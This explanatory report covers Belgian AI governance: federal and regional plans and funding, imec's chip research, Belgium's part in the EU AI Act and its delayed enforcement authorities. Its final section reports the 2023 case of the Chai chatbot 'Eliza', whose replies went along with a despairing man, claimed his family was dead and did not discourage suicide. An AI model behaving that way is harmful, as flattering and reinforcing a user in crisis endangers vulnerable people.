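# Belgium and artificial intelligence: national plans, the EU AI Act and autonomous-weapons diplomacy

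## Who makes AI policy in Belgium, and what have its governments planned and paid for?

Belgium is a federal state of just under twelve million people that has had a larger part in the politics of artificial intelligence (AI) than its size suggests. It chaired the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate EU law, when the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. A Belgian diplomat chaired the United Nations expert talks on autonomous weapons in 2021. The university town of Leuven is also home to imec, a research centre where the world's big chipmakers try out manufacturing methods years before they use them. Within Belgium, no single government is in charge of AI policy.

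Three Regions (Flanders, Wallonia and Brussels-Capital) handle matters tied to territory, such as economic development, employment policy and most transport. Three Communities (Flemish, French and German-speaking) run education, culture and parts of health care. Each has its own parliament, government and budget, except that Flanders has merged its Region and Community into one set of institutions. The federal state remains responsible for justice, defence, most of social security, telecommunications and consumer protection. None of these governments ranks above the others, so a federal minister cannot instruct a Walloon minister.

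Under the special law on institutional reform of 8 August 1980, each government funds research in the fields it governs. The Communities run the universities and the Regions run industrial policy, so together they hold most of the research budget. The federal state mainly funds space research, its own scientific institutes and studies for its own departments. A federal AI plan can therefore commit federal ministries, but it depends on the Communities and Regions, which have their own plans, for laboratories, schools and company subsidies.

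### From AI4Belgium to the convergence plan

A group of outside experts made the first attempt at a countrywide strategy, at the request of Alexander De Croo, then deputy prime minister, and Philippe De Backer, the minister for the digital agenda. The group published its recommendations in March 2019 under the name AI4Belgium. It wanted a "new learning deal" to retrain workers, a responsible data strategy, help for companies adopting AI, more support for research and start-ups, and better public services. It estimated the investment needed at €1 billion or more by 2030. By then the federal government could do little beyond current business, because it had lost its majority in December 2018. Belgium did not have a majority government again until October 2020.

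The 2019 initiative AI4Belgium survives as a working coalition, but without the billion in funding. The Belgian federal government's *Plan National de convergence pour le développement de l'intelligence artificielle* (2022) lists its founders as the technology industry federation Agoria, several AI networks and FPS BOSA, the federal ministry (Federal Public Service) that handles budget, personnel and IT for the rest of the administration. BOSA still runs the coalition, which has members from all three Regions. The coalition was active in 2026, when news.belgium.be's *EU AI Week 2026* (2026) announced more than 40 events across the country for March, including a hackathon in which 120 people would build AI agents for office work such as preparing public tenders.

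The federal government's own plan came three and a half years later, when ministers approved the National Convergence Plan for the Development of Artificial Intelligence on 28 October 2022. *National convergence plan for the development of artificial intelligence*, a summary page from the ministry BOSA, lists nine objectives: trustworthy AI, cybersecurity, competitiveness, a data economy and its infrastructure, health care, mobility, the environment, lifelong training, and better public services. Mathieu Michel, then state secretary for digitalisation, presented the plan as a way to make Belgium a European leader in AI. Belga News Agency's *Belgium wants to become European leader in AI* reported at the time that the plan was also meant to bring together efforts fragmented by the division of powers.

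The nine objectives contain 70 lines of action, including twelve on public services and only four on mobility. Some are fairly specific, such as a partnership with the European Space Agency on satellite data, or a legal framework for "sandboxes", in which companies test a product under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed. Many more commit officials to encouraging, mapping, exploring or raising awareness. The line on collective labour agreements says only that they "could" include AI training. None of the 70 has a stated budget or deadline.

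BOSA steers the work, tracks the budget and monitors Belgian AI. FPS Economy handles legal matters (in 2022, negotiating the AI Act), consumer protection, standards and the accreditation of certifying bodies. An Orientation Committee of six French-speaking and six Dutch-speaking members oversees both. Its members come from ministers' offices, the two ministries, universities, the National Labour Council, the social security institutions, the national cybersecurity centre and the telecoms regulator BIPT, which the government later chose to lead supervision under the AI Act. The Regions and Communities may send observers, an odd role given that they pay for most of the research, though it respects their autonomy.

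The plan has no overall budget. It gives a figure for only one investment, a "deep tech" fund of about €75 million, which was a recommendation carried over from a 2020 plan by the federal state's investment company. Such a fund would have bought stakes in young firms rather than paid for the 70 lines of action.

The best outside check on how much of this happened is the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a 2024 survey and interviews. The observatory exists, as does an independent federal advisory committee on data and AI ethics, set up in May 2024. The Orientation Committee dates from the same month, nineteen months after ministers approved the plan it was supposed to guide and only weeks before the federal election that ended the government's term. A federal AI Fund at BOSA provides €3 million a year for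 applied research in the plan's priority fields. The federal data strategy was still under development. The plan had stated that Belgium could become the European centre for AI in health care, but the OECD found that the country "currently lacks a unified national AI roadmap" in that field and that implementation was fragmented across the Regions. The country note relies on Belgian authorities' own reports, so any errors probably make progress look better than it was.

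Agoria, which lobbies for technology companies, has been much harsher. In Solutions Magazine's *The lack of an AI strategy*, an interview given a year into the current parliamentary term, Agoria's chief executive, Bart Steukers, complained that Belgium had no national AI plan. The article adds that the 2022 plan never turned into "action, projects, or investment budgets". Agoria wants larger tax deductions for AI projects, which gives it a reason to make the situation look bad. Its criticism is close to right about budgets but overstates the lack of action, since the committees, the observatory and the fund all exist.

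Bart De Wever's government, which took office in February 2025, has kept the plan and talks of updating it. Vanessa Matz became the first federal minister responsible for digitalisation, AI and privacy (Kroet, 2025, *Belgium to harness AI to find criminals with first dedicated minister*). A year later, announcing the EU AI Week, Matz cited "the update" of the convergence plan, again with nine priorities, and a federal charter for responsible AI in public services. She gave no adoption date or budget. The same week, a committee of the Chamber of Representatives, the lower house of parliament, debated the 2026 digital budget (Prévot, 2026, *Avis sur la section 06*). Michael Freilich, whose party leads the governing coalition, said the ambitions were high but the budgets had barely changed from earlier years. Dieter Keuten, from the opposition, pointed out that the government was re-announcing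 a data strategy and that the sandboxes, which had been a line of action in 2022, were now the subject of a new study.

Two newer projects may matter more than the update. In July 2026 the Council of Ministers decided to create a Federal Digital Agency inside BOSA. Its tasks will include AI, cloud storage, cybersecurity and data management, and it is supposed to save €100 million, according to BRF's *Neue Digitalagentur für föderale Dienste soll 100 Millionen einsparen*. The prime minister's office (SPF Chancellerie du Premier Ministre) said the first phase would focus on governance, and that Matz still had to work out the staffing and a funding model for what follows.

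The other project concerns computing power. With the Regions' backing, Matz applied to the European Commission for an AI Factory, a centre that gives researchers and companies an AI supercomputer and help using it (The Brussels Times, *Belgium applies for European AI factory*). An MP reminded Matz in the Chamber committee that the Commission had turned the bid down while selecting six other countries. Belgium did win an AI Factory Antenna, a smaller support centre linked to a factory elsewhere. By December 2025, Poelmans was presenting it to future users in *Belgium joins the network of AI Factories and AI Factory Antennas* (2025).

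Belgian companies have taken up AI quickly. According to a Commission report that the Council of the EU circulated in 2025, 13.8% of firms used it in 2023 and 24.7% in 2024. The figure for 2025 was 34.5%, against an EU average of just under 20%, and Belga News Agency's *Belgium ranks among top 5 in Europe for AI use by businesses* quoted Matz calling for "an ambitious and coherent strategy" to build on it. It is hard to credit the federal plan with this growth, because adoption rose across Europe in the same years and the subsidies and advice available to Belgian firms come mostly from the Regions.

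### What the Regions pay for

The OECD's figures show where the money is.

| Government | Programme | Reported sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | AI policy plan, including the Flanders AI Research Program | €35 million a year | plan began in 2019; sum for 2024 | Research, adoption by companies, training and ethics |
| Flanders | Ordinary research and innovation grants that went to AI | €118.5 million | 2024 | Projects proposed by companies and universities |
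| Wallonia | AI support under Digital Wallonia, including DigitalWallonia4.ai | €13 million | 2020–2025 | Advice and trial projects for companies and public bodies |
| Wallonia | ARIAC | about €32 million | from 2021 to 2025 or 2026 | Research on trustworthy AI |
| Brussels | FARI | not reported | since 2021 | AI, data and robotics for the city |
| Federal state | AI Fund | €3 million a year | start not reported | Applied research in the federal plan's priority fields |

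Flanders spent €153.5 million on AI in 2024, roughly fifty times the federal fund. Less than a quarter of that belonged to the Flemish AI plan. The rest went to applicants with AI projects through the Region's normal funding channels, including about €97 million from the innovation agency VLAIO and €22 million from the research foundation FWO. The OECD note gives €35 million a year both for the whole plan and for the Flanders AI Research Program, which is only one part of it. The figure almost certainly covers the whole plan, since Flanders launched it in 2019 with €32 million a year: €12 million for research, €15 million for adoption by companies, and €5 million for training, ethics and public awareness. An external evaluation in 2024 concluded that Flanders should get better at moving research results into industry.

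The Walloon programme, DigitalWallonia4.ai, is smaller and works more closely with individual firms. Under its Start IA scheme, a company gets 40 hours with an AI expert, who reviews its business and data and identifies projects worth trying. Tremplin IA then supports a six-month proof of concept. Digital Wallonia has backed more than 790 AI projects in this way on a budget of €13 million, or about €16,000 each. For research, a single large project called ARIAC funds 107 researchers. It runs through TRAIL, an alliance of five universities and four research centres, and covers how people work with AI systems, what makes them trustworthy, and how to combine and optimise models.

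The two Walloon budgets average about €7.5 million a year, or about €2 per inhabitant. The Flemish plan costs about €5 per inhabitant a year. The comparison is rough because it leaves out ordinary research grants in both regions, which the OECD reports only for Flanders.

Brussels's two free universities, the Dutch-speaking VUB and the French-speaking ULB, founded the FARI institute in 2021. It coordinates some 300 researchers on subjects such as public safety and sustainable cities. The Brussels Region's research agency, Innoviris, has an AI strategy for 2024 to 2029. The OECD could give no budget figure for FARI or the strategy.

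Belgium's progress towards the €1 billion that AI4Belgium called for depends on which governments' spending is counted. At its 2024 pace, Flanders alone would spend that much in six and a half years, while the federal fund would take more than three centuries. The governments sometimes pay jointly, as they did for Belgium's share in European supercomputers, including LUMI in Finland. The federal state and Wallonia contributed €5 million each, Flanders €3.5 million and Brussels €2 million.

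### imec and the chips underneath

The largest Flemish contribution to AI comes from imec, a non-profit microelectronics centre in Leuven. The Flemish government founded it in 1984, before any of these plans, and most of its work falls outside them. Imec does a good deal of work on AI itself and coordinates the Flanders AI Research Program, but its international influence comes from its chipmaking research.

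Companies share the cost of early chip research at imec. Developing a new generation of chips takes years of trial with new materials, transistor shapes and machines, and much of that work is the same for every manufacturer. Chipmakers, equipment builders and materials suppliers therefore pay to join common programmes and send their own engineers. They test ideas on full-size silicon wafers in imec's cleanroom, and each company uses the results to develop its own production process. Competitors such as TSMC, Samsung and Intel have worked side by side at imec. imec makes prototypes and small series but does not produce chips in volume.

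Public money is the smaller part of imec's income. The OECD lists €150 million for imec in 2022, when its total revenue was around €850 million, most of it from contracts with industry. European projects bring in further money. One, PREVAIL, brought €20 million from the EU and Flanders for prototyping "edge" AI chips, which run models inside a device such as a car or a camera rather than in a data centre.

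Part of the EU Chips Act of 2023 pays for pilot lines, small production lines where companies and universities can try a technology before any factory offers it. Imec hosts the most advanced of these, NanoIC, which aims at generations beyond "2 nanometres" (a trade label that no longer corresponds to a length on the chip). About €1.4 billion of its €2.5 billion budget comes from the EU and from national and regional governments, and the rest from companies, chiefly ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the most advanced lithography machines. The line opened officially in February 2026. Outside designers can use its process design kits, which are sets of rules and models, to lay out and simulate a chip in a technology that nobody yet manufactures.

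The pilot line's most important tool is a new kind of lithography machine. Lithography prints a circuit pattern by projecting light through optics onto a wafer coated with light-sensitive material, and a standard formula gives the smallest feature that a single exposure can print:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather and focus. The factor k₁ covers the rest of the process, and for a dense pattern of lines it cannot go below 0.25 in one exposure. Today's best factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres with an aperture of 0.33. With k₁ at 0.3, that gives 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33, or about 12.3 nanometres. "High-NA" machines use the same light but widen the aperture to 0.55, which lowers the figure to about 7.4 nanometres. Since features shrink in both directions,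 nearly 2.8 times as many fit on the same area.

Factories can already print finer lines with the older machines by splitting one pattern over two or more exposures, but every extra exposure adds cost and a chance of misalignment. High-NA also has drawbacks. The depth over which the image stays sharp falls with the square of the aperture, so the light-sensitive layer has to be thinner and the wafer flatter. The optics also print only half the usual area at a time, about 429 square millimetres instead of 858. The largest AI processors fill nearly the whole of the older field, so their designers would have to stitch two exposures together or build the processor from smaller pieces.

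imec and ASML opened a joint High-NA laboratory in Veldhoven, in the Netherlands, in June 2024. That summer imec printed logic patterns with lines 9.5 nanometres wide in a single exposure. Put that width into the formula with the old aperture and k₁ comes out at 0.23, below the physical limit; with the new one it is a comfortable 0.39. In early 2025 imec went from printing to electrical tests and reported that more than 90% of its test structures with 10-nanometre metal lines worked. ASML delivered a High-NA machine of the newer EXE:5200 type to Leuven in March 2026, and imec expected to have it fully qualified in the last quarter of the year. That puts the technology past the stage of demonstration, though a yield on test structures is still a long way from a yield on finished processors. TSMC, which makes most of the world's AI processors, said in 2025 that it could build its next generations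 without High-NA.

For Belgium, imec means skilled jobs, spin-off companies and a place in discussions that a country of its size would not normally join. For Europe, it is one of the few points in the AI chip supply chain where others need something European, along with ASML's machines and the German optics inside them. But imec also depends on foreign manufacturers continuing to pay to take part, and they use what they learn in Leuven in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A European start-up can design a processor with a NanoIC kit, but no European factory can make it in quantity. TSMC's plant under construction in Dresden is meant to make much older generations of chips, mainly for cars and industry. The memory stacked beside AI processors comes from South Korean and American companies, and most of the advanced packaging that joins the two happens in Asia. If those suppliers stopped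 shipping, research in Leuven could not keep Belgian data centres supplied with accelerators.

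## What did Belgium do for the EU AI Act, and can it enforce the Act at home?

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states. Its rules get stricter as the potential harm from an AI system increases. It bans a short list of uses. Belga News Agency's *EU's AI Act gets green light* named manipulation of people's behaviour, social scoring, predictive policing based on profiling, and systems that infer someone's race, religion or sexual orientation from biometric data. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers have to control the risks, check the training data, keep technical records and make sure a person can oversee the system. These systems include AI built into products that already need safety checks, such as lifts and medical devices (Annex I of the Act), and AI for sensitive purposes such as recruitment, exam marking and credit scoring (Annex III).

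The main duty for chatbots and deepfakes is to tell people that they are talking to a machine or looking at generated material. Lexgo's *AI in your company* explains that most systems, including spam filters, get no new obligations. Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, require developers to document the models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Act does not cover systems used only for military purposes.

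### The 2024 presidency

Belgium chaired the Council of the EU from January to June 2024, and Mathieu Michel, the state secretary for digitalisation, presided over the ministers who adopted the Act. A Council presidency influences the timing and wording of laws because its officials chair the meetings of experts and ambassadors, draft compromises, decide when a text is ready for a vote and negotiate with the European Parliament on behalf of all the governments. But the presidency gets no extra vote and has to stay within what the other governments will accept, and only the European Commission can propose a law of this kind.

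By January 2024, little was left to negotiate. Spain, which held the presidency before Belgium, had reached a political deal with Parliament on 9 December 2023 after three days of talks. That deal settled the most contested points, including police use of facial recognition and the rules for general-purpose models. Belgian officials still had to work out much of the legal text with Parliament and the Commission. In the second half of January, they sent governments a final version hundreds of pages long, less than two weeks before the ambassadors were due to vote on it.

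Press reports at the time named three governments with reservations. France wanted better protection for trade secrets and, with its start-up Mistral AI in mind, lighter duties for general-purpose models. In Germany, the liberal digital minister, Volker Wissing, worried about the burden on companies, and the coalition agreed to support the Act only days before the vote. Austria was concerned about data protection.

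These reservations mattered because of how the Council counts votes. A law like this passes if at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, support it. Blocking it takes at least four governments representing more than 35%. France, Germany and Austria have about 36% between them, so they needed only one more country, of any size, to block the Act. Italy was an obvious candidate, since it had joined France and Germany in November 2023 in asking for self-regulation of general-purpose models. Belgium put the deal to the ambassadors as a package on 2 February, without reopening the text, and all 27 approved it.

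Parliament then approved the Act on 13 March, with 523 votes in favour, 46 against and 49 abstentions. Lawyers and translators corrected the text in the EU's 24 official languages, and ministers gave the final approval on 21 May. Michel said they had "struck a balance" between encouraging the technology and respecting fundamental rights. The Act was published on 12 July and entered into force on 1 August (Arnould gives the full calendar).

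Belgium deserves more credit for the Act's timing than for its content. The Commission had written the proposal in 2021, the Council had settled its position under the Czech presidency in 2022, and Spain had negotiated the deal with Parliament. The deal could still have failed under Belgium's presidency. European elections were due in early June and Parliament held its last session before them in April, so a failed vote in February would have left about twelve weeks to find a new compromise. After that, the file would have gone to a new Parliament and to Hungary's presidency. Another competent presidency would probably have got the same result, because the governments had already put so much into the deal.

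### A vote against the code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a voluntary code of practice that sets out in detail how developers can meet them. On 31 July 2025, Belgium voted against the code in the AI Board, where national representatives advise the Commission, but was outvoted.

Belgium voted against the EU's AI code of conduct because of copyright concerns. EU law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access in order to mine them for data, unless the owner has opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out has to be in a form that software can read, and the developer's crawler has to respect it. According to Belga News Agency's *Belgium votes against EU AI code of conduct amid copyright concerns*, Belgium had proposed an easier opt-out, fair compensation for rights holders and a ban on searching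 websites that distribute illegal content.

The code does contain a narrower version of the last demand, limited to sites that courts or public authorities have found to be persistent infringers. Compensation was always going to be difficult, because a voluntary code cannot create a right to payment that copyright law does not grant. Belgium's stated objections did not cover the other two chapters, on transparency and on safety and security.

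The vote had no immediate effect, and the Board approved the code. Twenty-six companies had already signed it, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, saying the code added legal uncertainty. Vanessa Matz, by then the federal minister for digitalisation, did get the Commission to acknowledge that the code might need revision sooner than the law requires.

### Which rules apply now

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, so Belgium does not have to. The Office got its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. New disclosure duties began the same day (Monterie, 2026, *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen*). National authorities have to enforce most of the rest of the Act.

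The rules for high-risk AI systems were also due that August, but the EU postponed them. The Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, on 19 November 2025, and governments and Parliament reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Lexgo's *AI Act reloaded?* (2026). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026)). The new dates are as follows.

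| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models; deadline for countries to name their authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties; the Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
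| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses under Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products under Annex I |

The Omnibus also changed some of the Act's substance. *brAInfood*, a guide from the Flemish centre Kenniscentrum Data & Maatschappij, lists the changes. Employers no longer have to guarantee that staff understand AI well enough, only to support their learning. AI in machinery now comes under machinery law alone. Makers of any AI system may now process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and reduce bias, if they have no other way to do it and take proper safeguards.

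### The planned Belgian structure

The Act calls for three kinds of national authority. Market surveillance authorities check systems on the market, order corrections and impose fines. Notifying authorities approve and monitor the private or public bodies that certify some high-risk systems. Bodies that protect fundamental rights can demand a high-risk system's documentation when they need it for their work. If the documentation is not enough, they can ask the market surveillance authority to test the system.

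The telecoms regulator BIPT says in its annual report for 2025 that it will be both the notifying authority and the central, coordinating authority for market surveillance. Cullen International (2026), a regulatory research firm, counted Belgium among nine countries that had given their telecoms regulator a role in enforcement. BIPT already does the same kind of product control when it inspects radio equipment such as smartphones, and it coordinates Belgian supervision of online platforms under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

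Other regulators would keep their own fields, some of which the Act assigns. AI inside a medical device goes to the authority that already supervises medical devices, unless a country decides otherwise, and AI that a bank uses for lending goes to the financial supervisor. A country must choose a data protection supervisor for police use of AI and for some uses in migration and the courts. Belgium's Data Protection Authority keeps its powers under privacy law regardless of the AI bill. Belgium has not yet made public which body will get each of the remaining fields.

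The only part of Belgium's enforcement system already in place is its list of bodies that protect fundamental rights. Belgium has named 20, according to a tracker that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit working on AI risk, updated in June 2026. But the documents these bodies may demand are required by the high-risk rules, which don't apply to Annex III uses until December 2027.

FPS Economy has worked mostly out of public view. The OECD found that it was coordinating the Act's implementation in Belgium. BIPT helps draft the federal rules, but the government and the Chamber decide on them.

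BIPT had 228 staff in 2025 to cover telecoms, post, radio frequencies, network security, online platforms and some Brussels broadcasting. It wrote in its annual report that its new tasks, which include AI, "will require a staff reinforcement". In March 2026 the federal government approved a preliminary draft law that would also put BIPT in charge of the EU's Data Act, which covers access to data from connected products (Belgian Council of Ministers' *Mise en œuvre du règlement européen sur les données* (2026)).

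BIPT gets its funding from the telecoms and postal companies it regulates, which helps protect it from political pressure. This model suits AI supervision badly, because the makers of recruitment software or medical AI are generally not among those companies. Unless phone companies are to pay for AI supervision, the money has to come from the federal budget or a new levy. Matz has said that money is set aside for BIPT's new duties, but has not said how much.

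### Sixteen months late

Belgium was one of many member states that missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. In *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey of public documents, Pinto (2025) found that 21 of the 27 member states had not submitted an implementing law a week before the deadline. Pinto had no public information on Belgium's structure, although the coalition parties had already chosen BIPT in their agreement.

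In June 2026 the Future of Life Institute classed six member states as "unclear", meaning they had not appointed an authority. By late November only Austria, Belgium and Croatia still had none, according to Grüne (2026), a press release from the Austrian Greens. The release announced a letter from 81 Members of the European Parliament, from the Green, Left, liberal and social democratic groups, about the new ban on "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs of real people into nude images. The signatories wanted the Commission to enforce the ban from the first day without waiting for complaints, and to threaten infringement proceedings against countries without an authority.

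The Brussels Times published Matz's reply on 1 December in *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Matz said Belgium's sector-based approach took more legal work because the law has to appoint several authorities. The Commission already knew the planned structure. The Chamber of Representatives still has to approve the draft law and has set no date for a vote. The minister's office said only that BIPT would "likely" take the role. The gap is more awkward because Belgium had supported the ban during the negotiations between governments.

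The explanation is true, but it does not account for a delay of sixteen months. Ireland named 15 existing bodies as market surveillance authorities in 2025, and Finland's law, which also spreads the work over several regulators, took effect on 1 January 2026. Belgium's federal system adds a difficulty, because the Communities regulate most broadcasting. The same problem slowed Belgium down on the DSA, which applied in full from 17 February 2024. The federal state and the Communities agreed to make BIPT the national coordinator on 3 May that year.

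An infringement case would put pressure on the government but not produce a regulator quickly. The Commission first sends a formal letter, then an opinion, before going to the Court of Justice. Because the AI Act is a regulation, not a directive, the Court could normally impose a fine only if Belgium ignored a first judgment.

On 2 December, when the ban took effect, the Commission sent questions to Google, Apple and Meta about nudifier apps on their services under the DSA, which does not depend on Belgium's AI bill. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, people can also go directly to court over a breach, and the AI Office takes complaints about systems within its remit. That remit covers systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office therefore supervises Grok, the chatbot whose undressing of real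 people led to the ban, but a small app built on another company's model has no supervisor in Belgium.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Ghent sells a program that reads CVs, scores the applicants and sends an employer the best ten. Recruitment is on the Annex III list. The Act exempts some minor tools, such as one that only sorts files into folders, but never a system that profiles people. Scoring applicants is profiling, so the program is high-risk.

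From 2 December 2027, the company must have its risk controls, technical file and human oversight arrangements ready before it sells the program. It checks its own compliance, because outside certification is compulsory only for some biometric systems and certain products. BIPT would therefore not be involved as notifying authority. The employer has separate duties, including telling applicants that it uses the system.

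If a rejected applicant complained that the program marks down people who took time off to raise children, BIPT would most likely handle the complaint, possibly with the labour inspectorate, because no published plan names a special authority for recruitment. BIPT could demand the technical file and the test results. An equality body on Belgium's list could request the same documents and, if these were not enough to settle the matter, a technical test. If BIPT found that the program broke the rules and put people's rights at risk, it could order the company to fix or withdraw it within at most 15 working days. If the company did nothing, BIPT could take the program off the Belgian market and alert the Commission and the other EU countries.

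The maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a small or medium-sized one. If the Ghent company had a turnover of €20 million, its maximum fine would be 3% of that, or €600,000. It could appeal to the Market Court in Brussels, which already hears appeals against BIPT's decisions. A maker based in Germany or the United States would face the same rules for a program it sold in Belgium, though BIPT would need help from foreign authorities to inspect its offices.

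As of December 2026, BIPT can do none of this. Even if the Chamber passed the law now, the high-risk duties would not apply for another year, so the lack of a regulator has made little difference to this program so far. It would matter more if the company added a video interview meant to detect applicants' emotions. Since February 2025, the Act has banned emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission's guidelines apply the ban to recruitment. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover, but no Belgian authority can impose it. For now, BIPT offers companies a list of guidance (*Useful AI information for the sector*) while it prepares a helpdesk.

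Until the law passes, a rejected applicant's best route is privacy law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that a computer makes alone, and the Data Protection Authority can investigate and impose fines. The employer is usually responsible for such a decision. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can count as the decision if the client relies on it heavily. The same reasoning could apply to the maker of a program whose scores determine who gets an interview, though a court would have to confirm that.

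In September 2025 the Constitutional Court struck down the provision that let the Data Protection Authority write its own rules on matters such as which complaints it accepts, because parliament must set the essential rules itself. The old rules stay valid until 31 December 2026 at the latest. The government introduced a bill to fix the problem on 9 November and asked the Chamber to treat it as urgent (Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Wetsontwerp tot wijziging van de wet van 3 december 2017* (2026)). If the Chamber does not pass the bill by the deadline, companies will have an argument for contesting the authority's procedures.

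The applicant could also sue the employer for discrimination. Belgian law makes this easier than an ordinary claim, because once the applicant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove there was none. Those facts are hard to find, because applicants see only their own rejection, and the Act's requirement that makers of such programs keep a technical file does not apply until December 2027.

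## What followed the 2023 chatbot suicide, and who in Belgium works on AI safety and ethics?

The AI harm that drew most attention in Belgium involved a kind of consumer app that the AI Act barely regulates. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties, a health researcher with two young children, had died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot called Eliza. The article, *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza, my husband would still be here* (2023), drew on an interview with his widow and on the chat logs. The newspaper called the couple Pierre and Claire to protect their children.

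### What the logs show

Pierre had become anxious about climate change roughly two years earlier. He put his doctorate on hold, withdrew from his family, became very religious and came to believe that only technology and AI could solve the problem. He had not yet discovered the chatbot when Claire urged him, a year before his death, to go to a hospital emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty saw no reason to admit him or prescribe treatment.

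After he died, his family found the conversations on his computer and phone. La Libre read them and printed excerpts. The conversations began with overpopulation and the limits of economic growth. Replies from the chatbot, Eliza, almost always followed his reasoning and never contradicted him. Later replies included claims that his wife and children were dead and that he loved Eliza more than his wife. When he wrote about suicide, the replies did not discourage it.

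Claire concluded that Pierre would still be alive without Eliza, and a psychiatrist he saw from time to time agreed. They may be right, but the logs cannot show what he would have done without the chatbot, and he had been in difficulty before. The Flemish broadcaster VRT had known of the case for weeks and had asked the family's go-between whether Pierre had suffered from psychosis or taken medication that affects behaviour. It got no answers and did not interview Claire. No court or official inquiry has established that the chatbot caused his death.

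Mieke De Ketelaere, an engineer who teaches AI ethics at Vlerick Business School, was the go-between with La Libre. Lovens (2023) asked her what the logs meant in *Launching chatbots without having first tested the effects is not normal*. She had first suspected that a person was typing some of the replies, then learned that developers could not write live but could load samples of human dialogue into a bot. The interview also places the app's developers in "the dark web", which is misleading because anyone could install the app from Apple's or Google's store.

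People in Belgium who are thinking about suicide can call the Suicide Line on 1813, or an English-language helpline on 02 648 40 14.

### The app, and what its maker changed

Eliza was one of many characters on Chai, an app from the Californian start-up Chai Research. The character shared its name with a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. The app ran on GPT-J 6B, a free language model from the research group EleutherAI. The model has about six billion parameters, the numbers it learns in training.

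Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023) explain in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp* how people made such characters. A user chose a name and a welcome message, wrote a "memory" describing the character's personality and relationship to the user, and added a prompt that set the scene. The app apparently sent these settings and earlier conversation to GPT-J with every new message, and the model wrote a likely continuation.

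This may explain why Eliza agreed so much. If the text so far is a devoted companion talking to a man in despair, a language model is likely to continue with more devotion and more despair. It will not reliably drop the role and suggest a doctor unless its developers have trained it to or added a filter. Chai also ranked characters by user engagement and average conversation length, which gave creators who wanted a popular bot a reason to keep people talking.

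After the story broke, Chai added a message directing people who expressed suicidal thoughts to prevention services, according to Belga News Agency's *We will live as one in heaven*. This safeguard probably did not last. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned Chai about its practices from July to September 2025, and its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* lists Chai among the services that did not direct users to help when they detected self-harm in a message. When Chai's system flagged a message as inappropriate, a separate model replied that the text was inappropriate.

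Chai also did not check the output of all its models for harmful material. It told the regulator, eSafety, about changes it had since made or planned, including redirecting messages linked to certain harms as users send them. eSafety asked about protecting Australian children, so Belgian adults may have had a somewhat different service.

### The letter and the complaints

The Brussels Times reported that Mathieu Michel, then state secretary for digitalisation, had spoken with the family the week before the story came out. He called the death "a grave precedent", said publishers could not use algorithms to avoid their responsibilities, and promised to act against the misuse of AI. The first step was to establish who was responsible, but he did not say who would do that.

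Two days after the first report, La Libre printed an open letter by Smuha, De Ketelaere and colleagues (2023), with 50 co-signatories from law, engineering, medicine, philosophy and other fields. Nathalie Smuha is a legal scholar and philosopher at KU Leuven. She and De Ketelaere wrote the letter with Pierre Dewitte of KU Leuven, Yves Poullet of the University of Namur and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna.

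The letter called for a public awareness campaign, better education about AI, research on its effects on fundamental rights, and a wider debate about its place in society. It also called on developers to find and deal with risks before releasing a chatbot, and on governments to adopt a legal framework with preventive checks as soon as possible. It criticised the draft AI Act for not classing chatbots as high-risk, which meant that providers only had to tell users they were talking to a machine. Its other objection was that the draft banned manipulation only where this led to physical or mental harm, which is difficult to prove.

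Some of the authors acted without waiting for the Act. The *About us* page of the Safe AI Companion Collective (SAICC) lists its team as Smuha, Dewitte, De Ketelaere and Thomas Ghys, who runs a privacy-auditing company. Dewitte explains in *The risks of AI companion chatbots* that the group picked Chai over its competitors because Chai left much of the safety work to independent bot makers and rewarded them for engagement.

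The first complaint went to the Data Protection Authority on 15 April 2023. The complainants argued that the GDPR covered Chai because the app served people in Belgium, and that the Belgian authority could act alone because the company had no office in the EU. (If it had one, the authority in that country would normally lead.) Chai's privacy policy did not mention that the company processed the content of conversations. The complainants asked the authority's inspectors to find out what data the company held and what it did with them.

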